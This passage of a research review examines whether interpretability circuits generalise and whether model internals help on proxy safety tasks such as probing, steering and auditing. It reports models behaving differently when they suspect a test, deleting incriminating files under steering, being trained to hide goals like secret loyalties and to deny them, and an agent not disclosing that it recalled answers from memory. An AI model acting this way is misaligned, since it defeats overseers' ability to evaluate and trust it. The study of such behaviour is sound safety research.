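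In the same paper, a 51-million-parameter model was trained six times from different random starting points, and each version learned to repeat a code word mentioned earlier in the text. One version relied mostly on four heads in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing four other heads from that layer did no harm. In the other five versions, the method picked heads in the last three of the model's eight layers. A list of head numbers therefore may not carry over even to the same model trained again. The lists may also be incomplete, since the first version's four heads also mattered in one of the other versions, where the method had not picked them.

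The heads that make up the induction circuit also changed during training in the three larger models. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) found that the first induction circuit to appear overlapped with the final one by only 0.29 to 0.33, where 1 means identical sets of heads. Tigges and colleagues saw similar changes in smaller models.

The third paper, Xu's *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), is harder to reconcile with their findings. Xu looked for four of the head types from GPT-2 small's IOI circuit. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when Xu ablated each type. An answer counts as correct only if the right name is the model's top prediction.

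| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |

A different type of head matters most in each model, and Xu concludes that the procedure for finding circuits carries over but the circuits do not. The results support a milder conclusion, because S-inhibition heads matter in all three models. In OLMoE, ablating them left accuracy unchanged but cut the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95.

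The clearest conflict is over Pythia 1B, which belongs to the family that Tigges and colleagues studied. They found name movers to be essential, whereas Xu found that ablating them slightly improved accuracy. The way each study chose the heads may partly explain the difference. Xu took the five that attended most to the right name relative to the wrong one. Tigges and colleagues also required a head to pass a test of its function and to lower the logit difference when ablated. Self-repair could also contribute. When Xu ablated the name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, a much larger loss than the separate effects would suggest.

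Where a head attends can be a poor guide to what it does. In another task, Pythia 1B was given a text about two people and had to name the city one of them lived in. Ablating the five heads that seemed to look up the city raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, whatever it is, and their output seems to have been interfering with the correct answer.

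Xu also reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 cannot do the IOI task, preferring the right name on only 57% of prompts. This model is probably not OpenAI's, which would explain why the result seems to contradict the original study. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes the GPT-2 of that size that it used as a copy trained on a different collection of web text. If both papers used the same copy, a model with exactly the same design as GPT-2 small may lack the circuit because it never learned the behaviour.

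The comparisons suggest that the types of head and some steps of the algorithm carry over, at least within one model family. They give little reason to expect the same head numbers, or the same balance between types, in a model from another developer.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A description can fit every example researchers have tried and still fail on a new kind of input. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested this for the kind of simplification used on Chinchilla, which replaces a head's full queries and keys with a few directions.

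SVD keeps the directions that vary most in a particular sample. Suppose a head's keys vary between −5 and 5 in one direction and between −0.1 and 0.1 in another. A simplified model that keeps only the first direction loses little of the variation in that sample. But if new inputs vary between −5 and 5 in the second direction, the simplified model will lose a difference that the original can use.

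Friedman and colleagues trained small two-layer models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. They then replaced the second layer's queries and keys with simplified versions. On bracket arrangements seen in training, a simplified version using four of the 32 dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so a researcher who relied on the simplified version would have underestimated the model.

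Another simplification made the opposite error. The second layer puts nearly all its attention on one bracket, so Friedman and colleagues made that layer attend only to that bracket. The simplified version matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. The original then closed about 75% of them correctly and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone relying on the simplified version would have missed some of the model's mistakes.

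The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained on Java functions and tested on deeper nesting or on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger for predictions that depend on one exact feature of the context, such as bracket matching, and smaller where many local clues point to the same answer. This is a concern because circuit researchers favour tasks with exact rules. But the models were trained for the experiment, and the study tested simplified heads instead of whole circuits. The Chinchilla study's test with random letters is a closer case, and the simplified account failed only partly there.

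### Small changes to an arithmetic task

An explanation can also fail because the model uses different components for what looks like the same task. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (Sun, Sun and Shepard, 2024) examined addition in Gemma 2 2B. The study varied the length of each number from one to eight digits, giving 64 versions of the task, and measured the effect of patching every attention head on each version.

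The influential heads fell into three groups that matched earlier differences in accuracy. When both numbers had the same length, most of these heads were in layers 14 to 17. When one number had a single digit, they formed an early cluster and a late one, and which heads mattered depended on which number was longer. In the remaining cases, they were spread through the model and included many from the other two groups. A circuit extracted from four-digit sums would therefore be a poor guide to how the model adds a six-digit number to a three-digit one.

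Sun and colleagues describe these differences as changes of algorithm, which goes further than their evidence supports. They compared which heads mattered, not what the heads computed, and Pythia's IOI circuit shows that heads can change while the main steps stay the same. They also left the MLP layers out of the patching because they assumed that heads carry out the algorithm. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, so some of the differences could come from comparing sums the model can do with sums it can't.

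### Changing the indirect-object template

The IOI circuit has been explained in detail, so researchers can test that explanation on new prompts. The circuit in GPT-2 small already varies with the order of the names within a template. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) changed the template by adding sentences that repeat the right answer. Wang and colleagues had tried similar prompts only on the full model, while Nainani and colleagues also tested the isolated circuit. In one version, a sentence saying that Mary was happy comes just before John gives the drink away, so both names appear twice. A longer version also says that Mary sat on a bench, so "Mary" appears three times and "John" twice.

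If the circuit removes every repeated name, the first version should leave it with no answer. If it removes only the most repeated name, the second version should make it output "John". The table shows the average logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Prompt | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
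| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The circuit still strongly favoured "Mary", while the full model's preference for "Mary" weakened. Nainani and colleagues traced this apparent generalisation to the way researchers test circuits. In the original prompts, "John" was the only repeated name, so the circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". The test replaces the signals on all other paths with averages. In the new prompts, "Mary" is repeated too, but the averaging removes that signal, and the remaining signal always steers the circuit away from "John". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends mainly to "John".

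Nainani and colleagues then extracted new circuits using the new prompts. These used all the components of the original circuit and shared 92% of its edges for the first version and 85% for the second. The differences were mainly extra edges from the added words. So the components carried over well, but the simple description of their function, "find the repeated name and choose the other one", cannot explain why the model still favours "Mary" when both names are repeated.

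This result supports the circuit more than it supports the tests used to evaluate it. Someone who measured only the original circuit's accuracy on the new prompts would have wrongly concluded that the explanation held, because the circuit no longer matched the model.

### Other behaviours

Much less is known about whether a circuit for one behaviour helps explain another. The best evidence is about whether different tasks share components. Sun and colleagues cite a 2023 case study by Merullo and colleagues in which one model reused circuits for two distinct tasks. Li and Subramani found many shared components across six tasks, but the overlap came largely from MLP layers that a model needs for almost everything, so it is weak evidence of shared mechanisms.

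Xu's comparison of four tasks is a more specific test. It identified previous-token heads using random text, then ablated them on unrelated tasks. In OLMoE, this lowered accuracy by 6 points on Greater-Than, 58 on continuing sequences such as days of the week, and 38 on recalling a person's city. Xu proposes that models of this type, which use only some of their parameters for each token, build many skills on previous-token heads. But the evidence comes from one such model, and ablating the same heads raised its accuracy on IOI by 26 points. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, previous-token heads were essential for IOI and made no difference to Greater-Than, so knowing that a model has these heads was not enough to predict which tasks would need them.

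These are all still narrow tasks with short answers. None of the studies tests whether a circuit for choosing a name or a letter helps to explain how a model plans a long answer, uses a tool or hides a mistake. Researchers could test this by using a known circuit to predict which heads will matter for a new behaviour, and recording the prediction before they search for that behaviour's circuit. They would also need to compare the prediction with a simple alternative, such as choosing the heads that matter for most tasks.

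## Does knowledge of a model's internals improve results on proxy tasks?

A circuit that holds for only one task could still be valuable if it helped researchers do something they otherwise couldn't, such as find a model's hidden goal. Researchers have compared interpretability methods with simpler ones on several proxy tasks. Access to a model's activations has often helped, but the best results have usually come from linear probes, simple steering vectors or well-chosen prompts. Hardly any of these comparisons included a traced circuit.

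### Classifying text from activations

A linear probe scores an activation vector $x$ as $w\cdot x+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are fitted to labelled examples. An SAE probe does the same with a few SAE features in place of the raw activations. If each feature stands for one concept, an SAE probe should be less likely to fit accidental patterns in its training data, so it might do better when examples are scarce or when new texts differ from the training texts.

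Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline had made the front page. They mainly used the activations of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. To build an SAE probe, they ranked the features by

$$d_i=\big|\bar z_i^{\,\text{yes}}-\bar z_i^{\,\text{no}}\big| ,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the average activation of feature $i$ on the training texts with each label. They then trained a logistic regression on the top 16 or 128 features. Its competitors were five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The measure was AUC, the probability that a probe gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example.

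To avoid choosing methods that happened to do well on the test data, the researchers picked one method per task by its score on separate validation data, and only then measured it on the test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without. Suppose the ordinary method with the best validation score has a test AUC of 0.90, and an SAE probe with a slightly higher validation score has a test AUC of 0.89. Adding SAE probes to the options would then lower the test AUC by 0.01.

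With plenty of balanced data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when examples were scarce, when one label was rare, or when the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the training labels.

Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test texts for eight tasks, for example by translating them, and found that the SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, which was to detect the phrase "living room", a feature for living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts but 0.64 on French ones, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

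Weak competitors can make a method look good. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 tasks, the share of wins for SAE probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes could now use the whole text, while the ordinary probes still saw only the last token. A fairer competitor learns where to look, using a query vector $q$ and a value vector $v$:

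$$\text{score}=\sum_t A_t\,(v\cdot x_t),\qquad A_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot x_s}} .$$

This probe is in effect a small attention head. Once it was among the options, the SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time.

The study also compared eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* shares Google DeepMind's doubts about reconstruction error as a measure of progress.

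### Harmful requests and deception

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test closer to a real safety problem. They trained probes on a Gemma 2 chat model with 9 billion parameters to detect harmful requests, including those disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also put harmful text inside harmless requests, such as a request to count the words in that text, so the probes could not rely on alarming vocabulary. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that the probes had not seen.

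An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature could not fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they worked on prompts similar to that data but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when it was applied to the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests the SAE had discarded relevant information.

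The SAE was more useful for checking the data. It revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as a tendency to end in brackets. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before comparing the probes, which may have helped the linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues likewise used SAE features to find wrong labels in a well-known grammar dataset, but then found that logistic regression could have led them to the same wrong labels.

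These results are evidence against using SAE features as inputs to a classifier, but not against using internals, since a linear probe also reads the model's activations. However, a probe does not explain how the model computed what the probe detects, so its users may not know when it will fail.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports that deception probes have an AUC above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but become unreliable when the texts change. In models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, training on a variety of writing styles restored average AUC to about 0.98 on styles the probes had not seen. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUC by only 0.032, while picking the best probe for each kind after seeing the results would have improved it by 0.108. Their experiments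 with synthetic data suggest that developers could reach the higher figure if they knew in advance which kind to expect. Neither method requires knowledge of a circuit, but both require developers to anticipate how future cases will differ.

### Suppressing awareness of tests

Google DeepMind's main example of a successful proxy task also allows a rough comparison between SAE features and simpler vectors. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. More than 80% of Sonnet 4.5's responses included a remark that it might be in a test, and none of the responses included misbehavior.

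The researchers then steered the model away from 14 vectors, one at a time, at every token. Ten were SAE feature directions, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". Each of the other four was the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts. In one pair, one prompt described the text that followed as a fictional scenario, and the other described it as a real one.

Suppressing any of the 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often. With most of them, misbehaviour stayed at zero or rose to 1–5%, and the highest rate was 8–9%. Suppressing ten random SAE features of the same length caused no misbehaviour, so the increase was not simply the result of disturbing the model.

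According to Google DeepMind, the most effective vector came from a single pair of prompts, and the SAE features did not beat it. The experiment doesn't give a precise ranking of the two kinds of vector, because with 100 scenarios a rate of 8% has a standard error of about 2.7 percentage points, and because Anthropic scaled the two kinds differently. In a second experiment, with longer simulated conversations, one SAE feature and one prompt-pair vector each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. The two methods seem about equally effective, which favours prompt pairs because they don't require training an SAE.

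Unlike prompt pairs, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can help researchers find concepts they didn't already have in mind. Anthropic compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one and found four SAE features that had become more active on the safety tests during training. They concerned fake content, fiction, machine-generated text and AI safety.

Anthropic also exposed the growing awareness of tests without looking at activations. If $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the logits of the new model and an older one, choosing tokens according to

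$$\ell_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}}-\ell_{\text{old}})$$

exaggerates whatever has changed between them. With Sonnet 4 as the older model, this made Sonnet 4.5 mention tests more often, and often earlier in its response.

The 8% figure did not hold in other tests. Suppression produced misbehaviour in at most a few of 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and in none of those about financial crime. Even the highest rate was below that of the older Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios. Anthropic concludes that awareness of tests explains only part of the new model's good behaviour.

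Nobody traced how awareness of being tested affects the model's decisions. Anthropic suggests that it might simply remind the model of its ethical principles, and leaves the question to future work with circuit-finding methods. The vectors might also represent both awareness of tests and a tendency to behave well, or the steering might damage the model's reasoning. In one steered response, the model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Some increase in misbehaviour would be expected under any of these explanations, so the increase alone doesn't distinguish between them.

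The problem has since become more pressing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did.

### Looking for a hidden behaviour

Marks and colleagues ran the best-known version of the hidden-goal task in 2025. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal as something sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful for, but an audit of one model can't show which tools help in general.

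*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. The researchers trained 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, into copies of Llama 3.3 70B. Some copies learned a behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

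The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
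| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, using varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, using varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Write the first words of the model's reply, using varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without varied prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steer the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

A second language model wrote the varied prompts, and its help accounted for most of the difference. None of the three best tools used the model's internals.

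Five tools used the models' internals: two kinds of steering, SAE features, a method that turns middle-layer activations into token predictions, and a model trained to describe activations in words. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. SAE features gave little benefit on any kind of model.

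The best tool, which has the model continue plain text, had a similar limitation. It succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 82.6% with the stronger training. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on conversation-trained models. Much of its success may therefore come from the artificial way the document-trained models acquired their behaviour.

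Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not tell the evidence from noise, or failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence. The poor result for SAEs could therefore be partly due to the agent's limitations. A skilled person might do better with the same features, but they did not test this.

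### Where a circuit has helped

None of AuditBench's tools, the probe comparisons or the Sonnet 4.5 experiment involved tracing a circuit. The clearest success for a traced circuit is earlier work from 2024, cited by Kantamneni and colleagues, in which Marks and colleagues used circuits of SAE features to identify bias in classifiers and remove it.

A circuit is well suited to removing unwanted features from a classifier because it shows which features lead to the classifier's decisions. If a classifier predicts people's professions but partly relies on their gender, a researcher could find the gender features in its circuit and remove them while keeping the features related to the work itself. A probe could show that the activations contain information about gender, but not whether the classifier uses it.

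Kantamneni and colleagues call this result promising, along with two others that used SAE features. They also point out that each of the three studies examined a single example in detail and that some made less rigorous comparisons with other methods. The IOI circuit's correct predictions about new prompts are weaker support, since someone could have found those prompts without knowing the circuit.

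### When agents are scored on published circuits

Researchers could study many more circuits if AI agents could explain them reliably. One proxy task is to give an agent a circuit that people have already explained and check whether it reaches the same conclusions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) shows how results on this task can mislead.

The researchers built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and tested it on six published circuits, including two for IOI. They gave it the list of components in each circuit and 20 prompts. For each component, it proposed hypotheses, ran experiments such as activation patching, and wrote a description. It then grouped components with similar roles. GPT-5 judged which of the published roles each description matched.

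The agent's answers agreed fairly well with those of human experts, but so did the answers of a simpler system that received one fixed set of experimental results and could not run more experiments. The agent averaged 14.2 tool calls per component and tested its ideas on new kinds of prompt, but it did not score consistently higher. A score based only on the final answer does not measure how carefully a system investigated.

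Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 ordinary texts it attended most to the preceding token only 42% of the time. An agent that described this head accurately could therefore lose marks.

The most serious problem is that the model could recall the circuit from memory. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.1 about the IOI circuit without giving it any experiments, it listed the heads by number and described their roles. Its recall was good, though it named five duplicate-token heads where the original study had three. During the task, it never mentioned recognising the circuit, and most of its descriptions didn't use the original study's terms, so someone who read only those descriptions could easily have missed the problem.

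A model can also guess. Without seeing any results, Claude proposed a plausible algorithm for tracking which object is in which box, another of the six tasks. Guessing is easier when there are few possible answers. The published circuit for Greater-Than has only two groups, so a random choice between them would be right about half the time.

To find out how much the agent relied on its experiments, the researchers mixed the real results with shuffled ones:

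$$\text{result}=(1-\alpha)\,\text{original}+\alpha\,\text{shuffled}.$$

On the IOI task, accuracy hardly fell at lower values of $\alpha$ but dropped substantially above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the scores. At lower noise levels, memory may have contributed, but the real pattern could also have remained visible. For example, at $\alpha=0.5$, a position that originally received 0.8 of a head's attention would still show at least 0.4.

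The researchers also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swap the query-key matrices of heads $h_1$ and $h_2$, then separately their value-output matrices, and calculate

$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac12\Big(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}}+\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\Big),$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much each swap changes the next-token probabilities. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. If a head's average distance is $a$ to its own group and $b$ to the nearest other group, its score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. With $a=0.1$ and $b=0.2$, the score is 0.5.

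For IOI in GPT-2 small, the published groups scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28, and the agent averaged 0.03. The measure seems to detect real structure in this circuit. In Pythia-160M, however, higher-scoring groupings were no more likely to agree with the published one.

This score doesn't rule out memorization, because an agent that recited the published groups would also get 0.21. It also measures only how the agent groups the heads, so an agent could describe every group wrongly and still score well. A better test would use unpublished circuits, or newly trained models whose mechanisms only the examiners know.

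### What would vindicate circuits

A model that scores well on a proxy task may still be unsafe. Barez and colleagues describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. They warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, and say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Their warning applies both to an unexplained probe and to a circuit that omits part of the mechanism. Circuits would have a clear advantage if researchers could use them to predict where a probe or steering vector will stop working.

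The Sonnet 4.5 experiment suggests a way to test this. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested had different effects in different sets of scenarios, and nobody knows why. Researchers with a circuit could predict which new scenarios would show an effect and which connection to cut, and record those predictions before running the experiment. Another team would make predictions with the same vectors, time and computing power but no circuit. If the first team did clearly better, and cutting the connection left the model's reasoning intact, the circuit would have helped in a way the vectors alone could not.

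AuditBench offers a second test. The best prompting tools raise the success rate only a little on models that learned a behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. If attribution graphs raised the rate substantially, they would be solving a problem that simpler tools have not. The improvement would have to appear across many of the 14 behaviours, because 16 audits of the same model are not independent tests.

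The SAE results are only indirect evidence against circuits, because the experiments tested features individually or as classifier inputs and did not use the connections between them. Smith and colleagues are nevertheless pessimistic about related methods, including the transcoders used to build many attribution graphs. Neuron circuits are worth testing separately because they don't require a trained dictionary.

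Repeated failures on tasks chosen by supporters of circuits would be much stronger evidence against the approach than a single failure by an AI agent, because the agent might have misused a good tool. Researchers should therefore also give accurate circuits to people and ask them to predict when a model will fail. If those people did no better than others who saw only the model's answers, the circuits would have failed the pragmatic test, even if they were perfectly faithful.
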